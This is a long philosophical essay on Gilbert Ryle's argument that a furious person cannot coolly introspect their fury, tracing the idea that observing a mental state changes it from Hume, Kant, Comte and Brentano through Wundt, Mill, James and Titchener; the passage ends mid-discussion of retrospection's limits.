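# Ryle's objection to introspection: does observing a mental state change it?

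## What is introspection, and why did Ryle doubt it?

Through introspection, you can learn about your own current or very recent mental states in a way that other people cannot. Some philosophers have wanted to base the rest of human knowledge on it, and psychologists once treated it as their main source of data. In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) denied that anything fits the usual description of introspection. One of his reasons was that a furious person cannot study their fury coolly, because anyone calm enough to do so is no longer furious. Later writers have drawn a wider worry from that remark, that observing a mental state may change it.

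Suppose you are on the telephone, somebody asks you for your account number a third time, and you notice that you feel irritated, without checking your voice or your grip on the receiver. Now suppose that you had instead seen your set jaw in the hall mirror and concluded that you must be irritated. You would have reached the same conclusion, but a friend standing next to you could have reached it from the same evidence. Few philosophers would call the mirror method introspection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) points out with a similar example. The irritation is the target state, the mental state that an act of introspection is meant to be about.

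Philosophers broadly agree that introspection yields judgements only about one's own mental states, and only about those that are happening now or have just ended. (Knowing that you were cross yesterday is memory.) Some add that introspection must be direct, with no inference from facts about the outside world, and some that it must take a special effort of reflection. Many also require that it detect something that was already there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this last requirement with a person who says in her head that she is now saying certain words to herself, and who makes up the words ("haecceities of applesauce") only as she gets to them. Her statement is true, and she knows it in a way nobody else can, but many philosophers would refuse to call this introspection because she made the statement true by saying it. Ryle's fury case is troubling for the opposite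 reason, since the fury exists first and inspecting it gets rid of it.

### The official doctrine

Ryle attacked a whole picture of the mind, which he called "the official doctrine". He traced it chiefly to Descartes and thought that most philosophers, psychologists and religious teachers accepted it with minor reservations, but he did not name these people. Daniel Dennett's essay *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* defends this omission by arguing that Ryle was looking for mistakes just beneath the surface of reflective thought, which few people avoid even though everybody can scoff at them once they see them.

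The doctrine holds that every person has a body and a mind. The body is in space and obeys mechanical laws, and anyone can inspect it. The mind is not in space, and only its owner can witness what happens in it. Each person therefore lives through two histories at once, one public and one private. Ryle's deliberately rude name for the doctrine was "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine".

The doctrine leads to a very lopsided account of what we can know. I can only make shaky inferences about your mind from the way your body moves, and strictly I have no good reason to believe you have a mind at all. But my knowledge of my own mind is "of the best imaginable kind", as Ryle put it. According to the doctrine, I get this knowledge through two channels, and it is important to distinguish them.

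One channel is consciousness. On this theory, a mental state cannot occur without its owner being aware of it, and this awareness takes no second act of attention. Ryle compared the supposed effect to phosphorescence in tropical seas, where the water makes itself visible by the light it gives off. When I discover that my watch has stopped, I am supposed to discover in the same moment that I am discovering it. This is supposed to go on as long as I am awake, whether I want it to or not.

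Introspection is the other channel, which a person uses deliberately and only now and then, usually to answer a particular question. You turn your attention to a current episode of your mental life and examine it, much as you might listen to a flute or savour a wine. Unlike listening, introspection needs no sense organ, and nobody else can observe the episode this way. In the bolder versions of the theory, it also cannot go wrong. Ryle wrote that the inner observer was thought immune to any counterpart of deafness, colour-blindness or dazzle.

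The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* uses "self-intimation" for the claim that you cannot be in a mental state without knowing it, and "infallibility" for the claim that if you believe through introspection that you are in a state, you are in it. Neither claim implies the other. Someone might never make a false introspective judgement yet overlook half of what went on in her mind, or might notice every pang of jealousy yet sometimes report one that was not there.

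The fury objection applies only to deliberate introspection. Someone who believes in constant consciousness could reply that the furious man knows he is furious without examining anything. Ryle therefore needed separate arguments against constant consciousness, and he gave several.

### Ryle's case against the two channels

Ryle's most sweeping objection is that there is no private world for consciousness to reveal. He thought that people who believed in one had made what he called a category mistake, which he illustrated with a visitor to Oxford who is shown the colleges, libraries and playing fields and then asks where the University is. The visitor assumes that the University is another item of the same kind, but it is the way everything he has already seen is organised. Ryle argued that talk about a person's mind is likewise talk about how the events of that person's one life are connected,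 with no second set of events behind them.

Ryle also has a simpler argument that does not depend on that one. People often fail to recognise their own states of mind. They deceive themselves about their motives, dream without knowing it, and sincerely deny being irritated when anyone in the room can see that they are. If consciousness worked as the doctrine describes, such mistakes would be logically impossible. This argument seems decisive against the full-strength doctrine, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers and psychologists now almost uniformly reject infallibility as well. It is less effective against weaker versions, such as the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm's claim that a person who is in a conscious state and reflects on whether she is in it will come to believe, with justification, that she is.

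Ryle also raised a regress objection. Suppose I am working out that each angle of an equilateral triangle is 60 degrees. My inference is about triangles, but I am conscious of a fact about myself, that I am inferring. Am I also conscious of being conscious of it? If I am, the layers of awareness never end. If I am not, at least one element of my mental life is not conscious, and the doctrine can no longer define the mental as the conscious.

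Ryle's first objection to introspection was that it would require a person to attend to two things at once. Someone who resolves to get up early, and observes himself resolving, has to think about both the morning and his own thinking. Ryle admitted that this might not be fatal, since practised drivers can hold a conversation while driving. But there must be some limit to how many things a person can attend to together, and someone who reached that limit while introspecting could not also introspect that act of introspection. If we know about such acts, we must know about them in some other way. And if some knowledge of our own minds doesn't rest on introspection, Ryle said, it is "open to question whether it ever does". This last step is weak, because some of that knowledge could still come from introspection even if the rest does not.

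Ryle's argument from disagreement is stronger. Theorists dispute whether we have volitions, inner acts of will that precede our movements. If they could all look inward and check, the question should be as easy to settle as whether the larder smells of onions, but it isn't. Ryle's last objection was the fury case, which he credited to Hume.

### How Ryle thought we know ourselves

Ryle still thought that people know a great deal about themselves, and that they learn it much as they learn about each other, by noticing what they do and say. A teacher learns that a pupil is lazy, ambitious and witty by following his work, listening to his conversation and noticing his excuses. The pupil can learn the same things about himself in the same way. In some respects he has more evidence, because he hears what he silently says to himself and is present whenever he makes excuses. In other respects he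 is worse placed than the teacher. To judge how lazy he is, he has to compare himself with other people, and it is hard for him to do that impartially.

This is convincing about laziness and wit, but much less obviously right about the irritation on the telephone, which you seem to notice without gathering any evidence. Ryle made two points about such cases.

One of Ryle's reasons for doubting introspection concerns what it is to be aware of what you are doing while you do it. He described a gardener who expects rain all afternoon without repeatedly telling himself that it will rain. The gardener leaves the watering-can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings, and his expecting rain consists in being ready for it in ways like these. A man whistling a tune knows what he is whistling in the same sense. He is prepared for the next bar and could name the tune if you asked,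 and he doesn't need an inner commentary to do so. Ryle remarked that stopping to produce one would break the man's concentration on the whistling, which is a small example of self-observation interfering with what it observes.

The other concerns talk. A man annoyed by a knotted shoe-lace tugs at it fretfully and complains about it fretfully. Ryle thought that complaining, like tugging, is one of the things annoyed people are in the mood to do, and that the complaint does not report the results of an inspection. He said the same of many sentences that begin with "I feel". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* quotes him as calling "I feel depressed", said in the right tone of voice, "a piece of conversational moping". It would be odd to reply "How do you know?", though you might wonder whether the speaker was sincere. On this account, if you snap "I'm getting annoyed"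 into the telephone, you express your annoyance without first observing it, so the question of whether observing it changed it does not arise.

Psychologists later found evidence for Ryle's view, at least about the causes of our choices. In a 1977 study described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked people which was of the highest quality. People preferred the leftmost pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and those who were asked about it directly denied that it had played any part. They had no inner view of what had moved them and, as Ryle would have expected, were no better placed than a bystander to explain it. But Nisbett and Wilson allowed that we can know our current sensations with near certainty.

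Ryle likewise accepted that we have twinges, thrills, tickles and silent words that no one else can discover by watching us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this among the reasons for not calling him a behaviourist, someone who thinks that talk about the mind is only talk about outward behaviour. He objected to modelling everything mental on these private episodes. Still, he never explained how we know about them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from gaps like this that there must be some method of self-knowledge that works only in the first person. That seems right, since you do not learn that your foot tickles by hearing yourself say so.

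### Two theories of the inner look

Most philosophers who try to describe such a method no longer claim that it never fails. Two of their theories keep the idea of looking inward.

According to the inner-sense theory, introspection is a kind of perception in which a mental state causes a separate awareness of it, roughly as a cup on the table causes you to see the cup. John Locke wrote of an "internal Sense" in 1690, and in 1968 the Australian philosopher David Armstrong described introspection as a self-scanning process in the brain. Armstrong insisted that a pain and the awareness of it are distinct and linked only by cause and effect, so introspection can be mistaken.

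On the acquaintance theory there is no such gap, because the state you introspect is part of your awareness of it. When you attend to an itch, your awareness contains the itch and could not exist without it. Bertrand Russell used "acquaintance" to mean direct awareness of a thing, without inference. More recent philosophers, including Brie Gertler and Anna Giustina, have developed versions of the theory in which the awareness contains the experience.

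The two theories differ, but both give a central place to inner observation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* notes. Ryle preferred retrospection, which is learning about a mental state by remembering it, either just after it occurred or long after.

In the telephone example, you turn your attention to your irritation, which calms you a little or perhaps makes you crosser. Then you report what you found. If looking at a feeling changes it, did you observe the irritation you had before you looked, or the irritation you had afterward?

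## What did Ryle argue about observing one's own fury?

Ryle made the argument in a single paragraph of *The Concept of Mind*, on page 166 of the 1949 edition. He called it "one last objection" to introspection and credited it to Hume, without quoting him. He wrote that nobody can coolly scrutinise certain states of mind while in them, because being in them means not being cool. His examples were panic, fury and a convulsion of merriment.

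His target was the official description of introspection as deliberate scrutiny of a current mental state. Psychologists who relied on such scrutiny had accused one another, often fairly in Ryle's opinion, of finding only what their theories had led them to expect. So it made sense for him to hold the introspector to a scientist's standards. The observer in his paragraph is a "sober experimentalist", and the argument runs like this:

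1. To introspect a state of mind is to scrutinise it, as a scientist would, while it is still going on.
2. Anyone who scrutinises something as a scientist would is dispassionate at the time.
3. By definition, a furious person is not dispassionate.
4. So nobody can introspect their own fury.

The argument is valid, so if its premises are true, anyone introspecting their own fury would have to be dispassionate and not dispassionate at the same moment. The same contradiction follows if you replace "furious" with "panicking" or "convulsed with laughter". But none of the premises is about whether observing fury changes it.

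### Definition, fading or attention?

I will call the argument set out above, which is the one Ryle gave, the definitional reading. His paragraph is easy to misread in two ways. The fading reading is that fury fades once you start to observe it, which is a claim about cause and effect. The attention reading is that fury depends on your thinking about the person who wronged you, and observing yourself uses up some of the attention this requires.

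Ryle's wording fits the definitional reading. He wrote that the observer's dispassionateness is absent "by the definition of 'panic' and 'fury'", and he did not mention fury fading or anything else that happens after a person begins to look. He also said that being in the state involves not being cool, and that being cool involves not being in the state. If this is a point about meaning, he made the same claim twice, just as "no bachelor is married" and "no married man is a bachelor" make the same claim. If it is a point about causes, he made two claims, since fury might stop you from calming down even if calm observation did nothing to end fury. The fading reading is closer to Hume, who had written about reflection disturbing the workings of the mind.

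Ryle distinguished the difficulty of observing one's own fury from the problem of divided attention. When he went on to recommend retrospection, he listed divided attention and the cool scrutiny of violent agitations as separate troubles that it avoids.

Ryle's chapter on emotion helps explain why he thought a definition could settle the matter. In it, he argued that being in a mood means being liable to do and feel certain things. Someone who panics even for a moment is liable to shriek, or to forget where the fire-escape is. He also thought that moods "monopolise", meaning that a person in one mood is not in any other, with some allowance for complex moods. If being furious is largely a readiness to shout and slam doors, a calm person, who lacks that readiness, is not furious.

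This makes the objection less independent of Ryle's denial of private inner events than he wanted. He meant his objections to introspection to hold even if such events existed. But someone who believes in them may think that fury is a feeling, and may ask why it cannot continue beneath a calm manner, as the ordinary expression "cold fury" suggests it can.

### A quarrel about a piano

Suppose Ruth and her sister are quarrelling over who should have their mother's piano. Halfway through a sentence, Ruth notices that she is shouting, but she goes on shouting.

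Ruth seems to have observed her own fury while furious. Ryle could reply that she noticed the sound of her shouting, which her sister noticed too. He pointed out that visibly irritated people sometimes sincerely deny being irritated, so Ruth might notice the shouting without noticing the fury. He could also reply that she caught herself shouting only after she had begun. Ryle thought that catching oneself doing something is always prompt retrospection. His example was someone who catches himself humming a tune after the first few notes are out.

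Suppose that Ruth thinks "I'm absolutely livid", and that she is right. It doesn't help to point out that her fury began before she noticed it, because she is still furious. Ryle's best reply is that Ruth has had an angry, hurried thought about herself without scrutinising anything, and that she would probably yell it if she said it aloud. He made a similar point about depression, writing that nothing would surprise us more than to hear someone say "I feel depressed" in the judicious tone of a detective, although that tone would suit "I was feeling depressed" very well.

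This reply saves the argument but leaves it with a modest conclusion, that Ruth cannot examine her fury dispassionately while she is furious. She can still know at the time that she is furious. Similarly, someone who has had panic attacks before may recognise a new one at its height and still be unable to find the door.

Many defenders of introspection need no more than this. Armstrong, the inner-sense theorist, assumed that a person can be directly aware of being angry, and be aware of it again an instant later because the anger has continued. He also thought that the awareness people need to direct their own thinking is usually much less than self-conscious scrutiny. Ryle's argument does not apply to awareness of that kind.

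The word "cool" is also a problem, because it could mean "calm" or just "attentive". If it means "calm", scrutiny probably doesn't have to be cool. A man who is furious about a solicitor's letter may search it line by line for insults, reading it much more closely than he would in a good temper. If it only means "attentive", the definition of fury doesn't prevent a furious person from being cool. Ryle's premises are all true only if introspection has to meet the standards of a dispassionate scientist, and hardly anyone outside the laboratory claims that it does.

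The argument is weaker still for mild states. Ryle counted irritation as an agitation, and he allowed that agitations can be mild. One of his signs of an agitation is that we can describe a person as too startled, or too amused, to think coherently. But that description is useful only because people who are a little less startled or amused can still think. Someone who has to give an account number over the phone for the third time is irritated, but can probably still think about their irritation.

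Ryle argued that nobody can introspect the enjoyment of a joke, because a convulsion of merriment is not the state of mind of a sober experimentalist. He overlooked that people enjoy most jokes without any convulsion, and can often tell you while they are still smiling that they liked the pun more than the ending.

### Would the fury fade?

The fading reading predicts that fury fades when it is observed, which may be false. When Ruth notices the noise she is making, she may feel embarrassed and calm down. But she may also get angrier, because her sister has once again driven her to shout.

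Even if fury always fades when a person observes it, it is unlikely to vanish instantly. If Ruth's fury takes ten seconds to fade, she has several seconds to observe it, and any mistake she makes will probably be about how strong it was. She would be unable to observe it at all only if it ended completely the moment she turned her attention to it, and Ryle offered no evidence that it does.

Ryle's argument would work even if observing had no effects. Suppose Ruth is furious, but the doorbell rings and she calms down on her way to answer it. She examines her fury only after that, and finds none. Ryle's argument would lead you to expect this, since she is now cool and therefore not furious, but the doorbell got rid of her fury.

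The attention reading is more plausible as psychology. While Ruth is listening to her own voice, she is presumably not working out her next accusation. But a short lapse of attention need not end a quarrel, and she may switch her attention between her sister and herself several times a minute. Ryle remarked that a man who has been vexed for weeks by somebody's criticisms still eats, works and plays games, and then relapses into being vexed. A fit of fury is much shorter, but it can probably continue after a brief moment of self-observation.

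Ryle's account of enjoyment supports the attention reading better than fury does. He described a golfer so absorbed in his game that he is reluctant to stop, or even to think of anything else, and held that enjoying the game amounts to this. To study his enjoyment, the golfer has to think about something other than golf, so the more thoroughly he studies it, the less he should enjoy the game. Ryle did not draw this conclusion. He also wrote that the golfer is "in no degree convulsed", so it is odd that he relied on convulsions to show that nobody can introspect the enjoyment of a joke.

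### Two other objections in the same section

Ryle had earlier objected that an introspector would have to attend to two things at once, though he admitted that this objection might not be fatal. He relied partly on people's own reports, writing that many are confident at first that they introspect, but become doubtful once they accept that they would have to attend to two things at once. That has little force against anyone who stays confident.

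Ryle also mentioned that some people would describe divided attention as rapid switching back and forth. If they are right, a man who observes himself resolving to get up early attends to his resolving only after he has stopped attending to the morning. Introspection would then be very prompt retrospection, which would have fit Ryle's view.

His other objection was that the series of inner observations has to stop somewhere, which leaves some acts of introspection that nobody introspects. Ryle considered the reply that we know about those acts through constant consciousness, but he rejected it because he had just argued that constant consciousness does not exist.

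Armstrong accepted that a series of introspective acts must stop, and saw no harm in it. He thought that the brain scans itself, so there will always be a last scanner that nothing scans. But that scanner could have been scanned, because the series could have gone on for another step. I think this is a good answer. Ryle could still ask how we know about the last act of introspection, but Armstrong can reply that often we don't.

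Either of these objections, if successful, would count against introspecting any state of mind, including a calm decision about when to get up. But the fury argument covers only agitations. It also doesn't depend on how much a person can attend to, because even someone with unlimited attention could not be dispassionate while furious.

### Whistling "Home Sweet Home"

Later in the chapter, on page 178, Ryle did describe a case in which commenting on an activity disturbs it. A man whistling "Home Sweet Home" breaks his concentration on the tune each time he announces, to himself or to others, that he is whistling it.

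Here, unlike in the fury paragraph, Ryle made a claim about cause and effect. He described interference, a change in a mental state that results from observing it or reporting on it. The interference is mild because the man's comment is true, he knew what he was whistling before he made it, and he can pick up the tune again at the next bar. It would make his report false only if he tried to report on the concentration itself, for example by stopping to announce "I'm completely absorbed in this tune".

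Ryle did not go on to argue from this example that people cannot observe their own minds without disturbing them.

### "Nothing disastrous follows"

Ryle's immediate, modest conclusion from the fury argument was that we can examine violent agitations only in retrospect. He wrote that "nothing disastrous follows from this restriction", because we have no less information about panic or amusement than about other states of mind. An hour later, Ruth can go over what she said, what set her off and how it felt.

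Ryle then argued that if looking back supplies enough data about some mental states, it could supply enough about the others too. But retrospection may work well for fury because fury is violent. Ruth's fury leaves her with a sore throat and a sister who remembers what she said, and both help her recall it. A faint unease during a meeting or the exact taste of a pear leaves much less behind, so retrospection's success with fury may tell us little about quieter states.

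Even if retrospection could supply all the data, people might also be able to introspect, just as someone who can tell the time by the church clock might also own a watch. To show that people can't introspect, Ryle had to rely on his other objections, which are meant to apply to calm states as well.

Ryle qualified the claim on the next page, writing that retrospection can do some, but not all, of what philosophers had expected of introspection. Recollections fade, and even if you recall yesterday's twinge perfectly, you may not know whether it was compassion or guilt. He seems to have concluded that retrospection can provide data about every kind of mental state, but that we then have to interpret the data in other ways.

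Ryle is therefore closer to present-day defenders of introspection than he sounds. If someone catches herself daydreaming a second after she began, this might count as introspection by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, but Ryle would have called it retrospection.

The philosopher Alex Byrne remarks in *Introspection and Evidence* that Ryle can be read as denying that people have any way of finding out about their mental lives that works only in their own case. But retrospection seems to be such a way. Ryle himself wrote that what I recall always has the form "myself doing so and so", and that I cannot catch you swearing in the sense in which I catch myself. He explicitly denied only that retrospection reveals facts of a special kind, since I can catch myself scratching in the same way as I catch myself daydreaming.

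### The missing premise

Later writers have drawn a general rule from the fury case, the non-intervention demand, which says that a process counts as observing a mental state only if it does not influence that state. Ryle's paragraph does not contain this demand, because he did not write that observing fury influences it, or that a person who influences a state fails to observe it. He also restricted his argument to agitations, whereas the demand covers every mental state, including a dull toothache or the thought that it is Tuesday.

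Getting from the fury case to the demand requires another premise, such as that if observing a state changes it at all, the observer has missed the state they set out to observe. The fury case gives this premise very little support. When Ruth is cool enough to be Ryle's scientist, she has no fury left to observe. But if you attend to your irritation on the telephone and it drops a little, you are still irritated, and there is still something to observe. The premise treats a slight change as a complete disappearance. Whether it is true depends on what observation requires in general, which Ryle did not discuss here.

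To conclude that introspection never happens, one would also need the premise that observing a mental state always changes it. A 1997 entry in *Notes on a Paulian Idea* recounts a conversation in which the physicist Max Planck argued along these lines with a philosopher named Haering. Planck held that determinism makes sense only where we can collect the data for a prediction without influencing the thing we are predicting. He added that knowing oneself is a conscious experience, and that every conscious experience involves a change of mental state. Since that mental state is what one is trying to know, he concluded that the knowing self cannot know itself.

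Planck's argument doesn't depend on coolness or agitation, so it would rule out observing a toothache just as much as observing fury. But the argument doesn't justify inferring from a change somewhere in the mind that the state a person is observing has changed. If I hear a bell while I have a toothache, my overall mental state changes, but the toothache may stay the same.

Armstrong had a reason to reject the non-intervention demand even where observing a state changes it. He thought introspection is useful because it lets people adjust their thinking as they go. Someone doing a sum in her head has to become aware of the stage she has reached to know what to do next, and that awareness affects how she continues. If the target state is the whole calculation, the demand implies that she has not observed it, even though she could not have finished the sum without keeping track of it.

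## Who raised the problem before Ryle, and does looking back solve it?

Ryle credited the fury objection to Hume without saying which passage he had in mind. The most likely one is near the end of Hume's introduction to *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), which discusses experiments and doesn't mention fury.

Hume wanted to study human nature by observation, as other people studied the physical world. To find out how one body affects another, he wrote, he only had to put them in the right situation and watch. But if he wanted to know how people react to an insult, he could hardly find out by arranging for a friend to insult him, because he would know what was coming and why. Hume thought that such "reflection and premeditation" would disturb the natural workings of his mind so much that he could draw no sound conclusion from the result.

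In this case the problem begins before the mental state he wants to observe. Hume might be completely right about what he felt when the insult arrived and still learn nothing about how people feel when an insult surprises them. So his worry is compatible with great confidence in introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the philosophers who followed Descartes in treating some judgements about one's own mind as infallible.

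His remedy was to stop experimenting on himself and watch how people behave in company, in business and in their pleasures. He hoped that carefully collecting and comparing such observations could produce a science as certain as any other. Ryle would have had little objection to this, because he thought that we learn about ourselves much as we learn about each other.

### Kant's two versions

Kant raised the problem at least twice, in different versions. In the preface to his *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786), which Giustina quotes in *Introspective Acquaintance*, he wrote that inner observation "alters and distorts the state of the object observed". Unlike Hume, he claimed that the act of observing a mental state changes it.

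Kant was asking whether there could be a science of the soul, and this was only one of his doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Philosophy of Science* explains that, by his standard, a proper science must be mathematical and rest on firmly supported laws. Scholars disagree about why he thought psychology fell short. Some say his reason was that mental events are ordered only in time, which has a single dimension and gives mathematics too little to work with. Others say it was that psychology can find regularities but can't support them with precise observations or successful predictions. If the second reading is right, the distortion matters more, since it would spoil the observations that the laws would need.

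Kant returned to the subject in *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), the manual for a lecture course he had first given in the winter of 1772. He wrote that a person feeling a strong emotion cannot study himself, because he does not observe himself while the impulses behind the emotion are active, and they are at rest by the time he does.

Kant's 1798 remark is much closer to Ryle's example of fury than anything in Hume's introduction. If Kant's 1786 remark is right, Ruth could examine her fury in the middle of the quarrel about the piano, but what she found would be distorted. If the 1798 remark is right, she would find no fury to examine. Ryle reached the same conclusion from the definition of fury, while Kant seems to have offered it as a fact about how people are.

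Kant also mentioned a difficulty for Hume's remedy. Someone who notices that another person is studying him becomes embarrassed or puts on an act, so watching people in company works only while they don't realise they are being studied. Kant recommended getting to know one's own townspeople first, then travelling or at least reading travel books, and he allowed history, biography, plays and novels as aids. Fictional characters can't become self-conscious when someone studies them. Kant thought that Molière and Samuel Richardson exaggerated their characters but took the main features from real people.

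### Comte's divided thinker

The French philosopher Auguste Comte, who founded positivism, gave psychology no place of its own among the sciences. In *Cours de philosophie positive* (1830), he sorted all observable phenomena into five classes: astronomical, physical, chemical, physiological and social. On this scheme, we can learn about thinking only by studying bodies or societies.

Comte's best-known argument against introspection, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a thinker cannot divide himself into two people, one who reasons and one who watches him reason. The observing organ and the observed organ would be the same, so Comte could not see how any observation could take place. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013) point out in *On the possibility and reality of introspection* that this argument has an ancient forerunner in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether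 there could be a vision that sees no colours, only itself and other visions, and answers that there could not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Comte's passage as the most influential statement of the worry that introspection interferes with its target. But the argument about the divided thinker is that I cannot observe my own reasoning, and if I cannot observe it, my observing cannot disturb it. The argument also concerns reasoning, which can be calm. Giustina finds a separate idea in the same lecture, that attending to a current experience modifies and so destroys it. Refuting the argument about the divided thinker would not refute this idea.

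The first claim is fairly easy to refute, because it assumes that the thinker is a single organ that can do only one job at a time. But in Armstrong's self-scanning brain, one part registers what another part is doing, much as you can use one hand to take the pulse in your other wrist.

Bitbol and Petitmengin reply differently. They deny that introspection needs a second observer, and suggest that it is the original mental activity continuing in a modified form, with a wider span of awareness. This deals with Comte's puzzle about division, but it seems to concede that introspection changes the mental state, since introspecting a train of thought would be a modified way of having it.

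### Brentano's anger

Franz Brentano used anger as his central example in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), seventy-five years before Ryle wrote about fury. In the passage Giustina quotes, he considered a man who wants to observe his own anger as it rages. Brentano wrote that the anger must by then be "somewhat diminished", so what the man set out to observe has disappeared. He said the same is true of every other mental state, and that we can never focus our attention on what we perceive inwardly, which he called a universal psychological law.

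Brentano stated the premise that Ryle's paragraph lacks. He held that attending to any mental state changes it, so the observer misses what he was trying to observe. Giustina, who has recently restated the problem for acquaintance theories, counts Ryle as a later exponent of the same critique. That fits how people have used Ryle better than it fits what he wrote.

Brentano inferred that the anger had "disappeared" because it had "diminished", but weaker anger is still anger. He could answer that the man wanted to observe raging anger, and that the raging is over. But then the man has only missed how strong his anger was.

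It is also unclear what diminishes the anger. Brentano wrote that the anger must already have diminished by the time the man *wants* to observe it. Perhaps people become curious about their anger only once it has begun to cool for some other reason. If so, they would seldom observe it at full strength, but not because observing it weakens it.

One example also does little to support a universal law. Anger is an easy case for Brentano because an angry person is focused on someone else. It is much less obvious that the taste of coffee weakens when you pay attention to it.

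### Can you notice a feeling without observing it?

Brentano thought psychology was still possible because we can be aware of our own minds without observing them. In inner observation, you give a mental state your full attention to get it right, which disturbs it. In inner perception, your attention is on something else and you are aware of the mental state only in passing. A man shouting at a bus driver attends to the driver but is also dimly aware of being angry. Bitbol and Petitmengin compare this to noticing that your telescope is vibrating while you watch a planet through it.

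Inner perception looks much like the constant consciousness that Ryle attacked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brentano believed that whenever we are conscious of a sound, we are also conscious of being conscious of it. Ryle's objection from self-deception therefore applies. But a scientific method need not work every time, so Brentano could give up the claim that we always know what we are feeling and still say that we usually do.

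It is harder to see how inner perception could tell a psychologist enough. Giustina describes someone who has a bad stomach ache but keeps working. The pain is there the whole time, though most of her attention is on the work. When a doctor asks her what it feels like, she has to turn her attention to the pain before she can answer. She presumably knew all morning that her stomach hurt, but she may not have known whether the pain was burning or cramping.

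The early laboratory psychologists wanted to know far more than that. They asked whether one sensation was exactly twice as intense as another, and how many dimensions are needed to chart the emotions. People cannot answer such questions about a feeling they are barely attending to.

Reporting a state you noticed in passing is also a problem, because you have to attend to something to describe it. If you attend to the state itself, you are observing it inwardly again, and if you attend to your memory of it, you are retrospecting. Brentano accepted much of this. He conceded that inner perception lacks the advantages of attentive observation and recommended combining it with retrospective methods, so his remedy is no more reliable than retrospection.

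Edward Titchener, a leading introspective psychologist in the United States, thought that practice could make up for some of these limits. Bitbol and Petitmengin quote him as writing in 1916 that trained observers could take mental notes while observing, and even written ones, without interfering with consciousness. The two writers suggest that Titchener's observers had learned to notice things outside their main focus of attention.

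That may be right, but it is hard to see how Titchener could have known that the note-taking did no harm. He would have had to compare the experience of someone taking notes with the same experience in someone who wasn't, and the second person could not have described it in the same detail. Titchener also wrote a 1,600-page training manual, and working through it might have changed the experiences a student was supposed to report. The student's reports could then have been accurate and still, like Hume's staged insult, a poor guide to ordinary minds.

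The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science criticizes the appeal to passive noticing for a different reason. To defend that appeal, psychologists came to describe consciousness as a field containing many things at once, some at the focus of attention and others at the fringes. This tied their method to one theory of consciousness, as if you could measure temperature only by accepting one theory of heat.

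This isn't necessarily fatal, because scientists often rely on a theory of how an instrument works, and this does little harm if they can check the instrument against another kind. But the introspective psychologists had nothing to check the fringes against. In their long dispute over whether people can think without sensory images, both sides relied only on introspective evidence, and the debate ended, in the encyclopedia's words, in "my introspection against yours". If one observer finds no image while thinking of a word, and another finds a very faint one at the edge of awareness, then by Brentano's law they cannot settle the matter by observing more closely.

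### Wundt's simple cases

Wilhelm Wundt, a pioneer of experimental psychology, shared Brentano's worry. He warned in 1897, in a sentence Giustina quotes, that the intention to observe a mental process "either essentially modifies the facts to be observed, or completely suppresses them". Accounts differ on what he did about it.

According to Giustina, Wundt followed Brentano in rejecting attentive self-observation and trusting only inattentive inner perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, reports that in 1888 Wundt used "inner perception" to mean calling up a memory image of a past mental process and examining it attentively. It adds that he also wanted psychologists to attend directly to experiences as they happen, and to vary the conditions according to a plan. The encyclopedia's account is easier to reconcile with the story that Wundt dismissed reports from anyone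 with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, since it is hard to see why observers would need so much practice if they were not supposed to attend.

On this account, Wundt avoided the difficulty by restricting what psychologists should introspect. He thought that observation by a well-trained person hardly disturbs the simpler processes, especially perception. Seeing red, for example, is more or less the same experience whether or not you are introspecting it. He thought the same of the basic processes of memory, feeling and volition. For everything else, he wanted psychologists to study language, myth, culture, and how people and animals develop.

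If Wundt was right about seeing red, Brentano's law is not universal, and how much observation disturbs a mental state depends on the state. This is much more plausible than Brentano's view, and it fits the history of introspective psychology. Introspective psychologists agreed on some questions about the senses, such as how weak a light or sound people can detect, but they never agreed about the structure of emotion.

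But the sensory work might have gone better simply because psychologists could check it, so that contrast doesn't show that emotions are more easily disturbed. When someone reports how bright a lamp looks, the experimenter knows how bright the lamp is, and can compare different observers' reports at the same setting. An experimenter studying grief has no comparable stimulus to measure.

Wundt's restriction also excludes most of what people want to know about their own minds. Ruth's fury involves what her sister said, what she thinks her sister meant by it, and thirty years of earlier quarrels, so it is not one of the simpler processes.

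### Waiting until it is over

John Stuart Mill and William James gave a more direct answer. They granted that people cannot properly observe a mental process while it is going on, but proposed examining it immediately afterwards. Mill made this reply to Comte in 1865, while defending what Scharff (2010), in *Mill versus Comte on Interior Observation*, calls the scientific promise of introspection.

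James developed the point in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that Giustina quotes. He wrote that psychologists must do more than have mental states. They must also name, classify and compare them and say how they are related, which they can do only "*post-mortem*". James thought that a feeling must be past before anyone can name or judge it. Yet he also wrote that psychologists must rely on introspection "first and foremost and always". He could hold both views because he took successful introspection to be a very prompt look back.

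James exaggerated slightly. The particular throb that made you say "my tooth hurts" may be over by the time you finish saying it, but the toothache is still going on, and that is the state you named.

Titchener also preferred retrospection, and in 1912 he offered several arguments for taking the disturbance less seriously. That year he also described introspection as ordinary scientific observation applied to the subject matter of psychology. He thought it was at least as difficult as observation in physics, which is why students needed so much training. If the comparison is right, the disturbance is another technical difficulty, and looking back promptly is one way to deal with it.

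So when Ryle recommended retrospection, he was recommending something that several of the leading introspective psychologists had recommended before him.

Retrospection completely solves one part of the problem, which is that observing a mental state changes it. Causes don't work backwards, so nothing Ruth does this evening can change how furious she was this afternoon. If this were the only problem with introspection, Mill and James would have solved it.

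### What memory loses and adds

Ryle admitted that recollections fade, and Wundt had already found two more specific faults with them. Wundt pointed out that you can work only with what you remember. If you look again at a piano, you may find a scratch you missed the first time. But if Ruth did not notice during the quarrel whether she felt some fear along with her fury, she cannot find out by going over it again.

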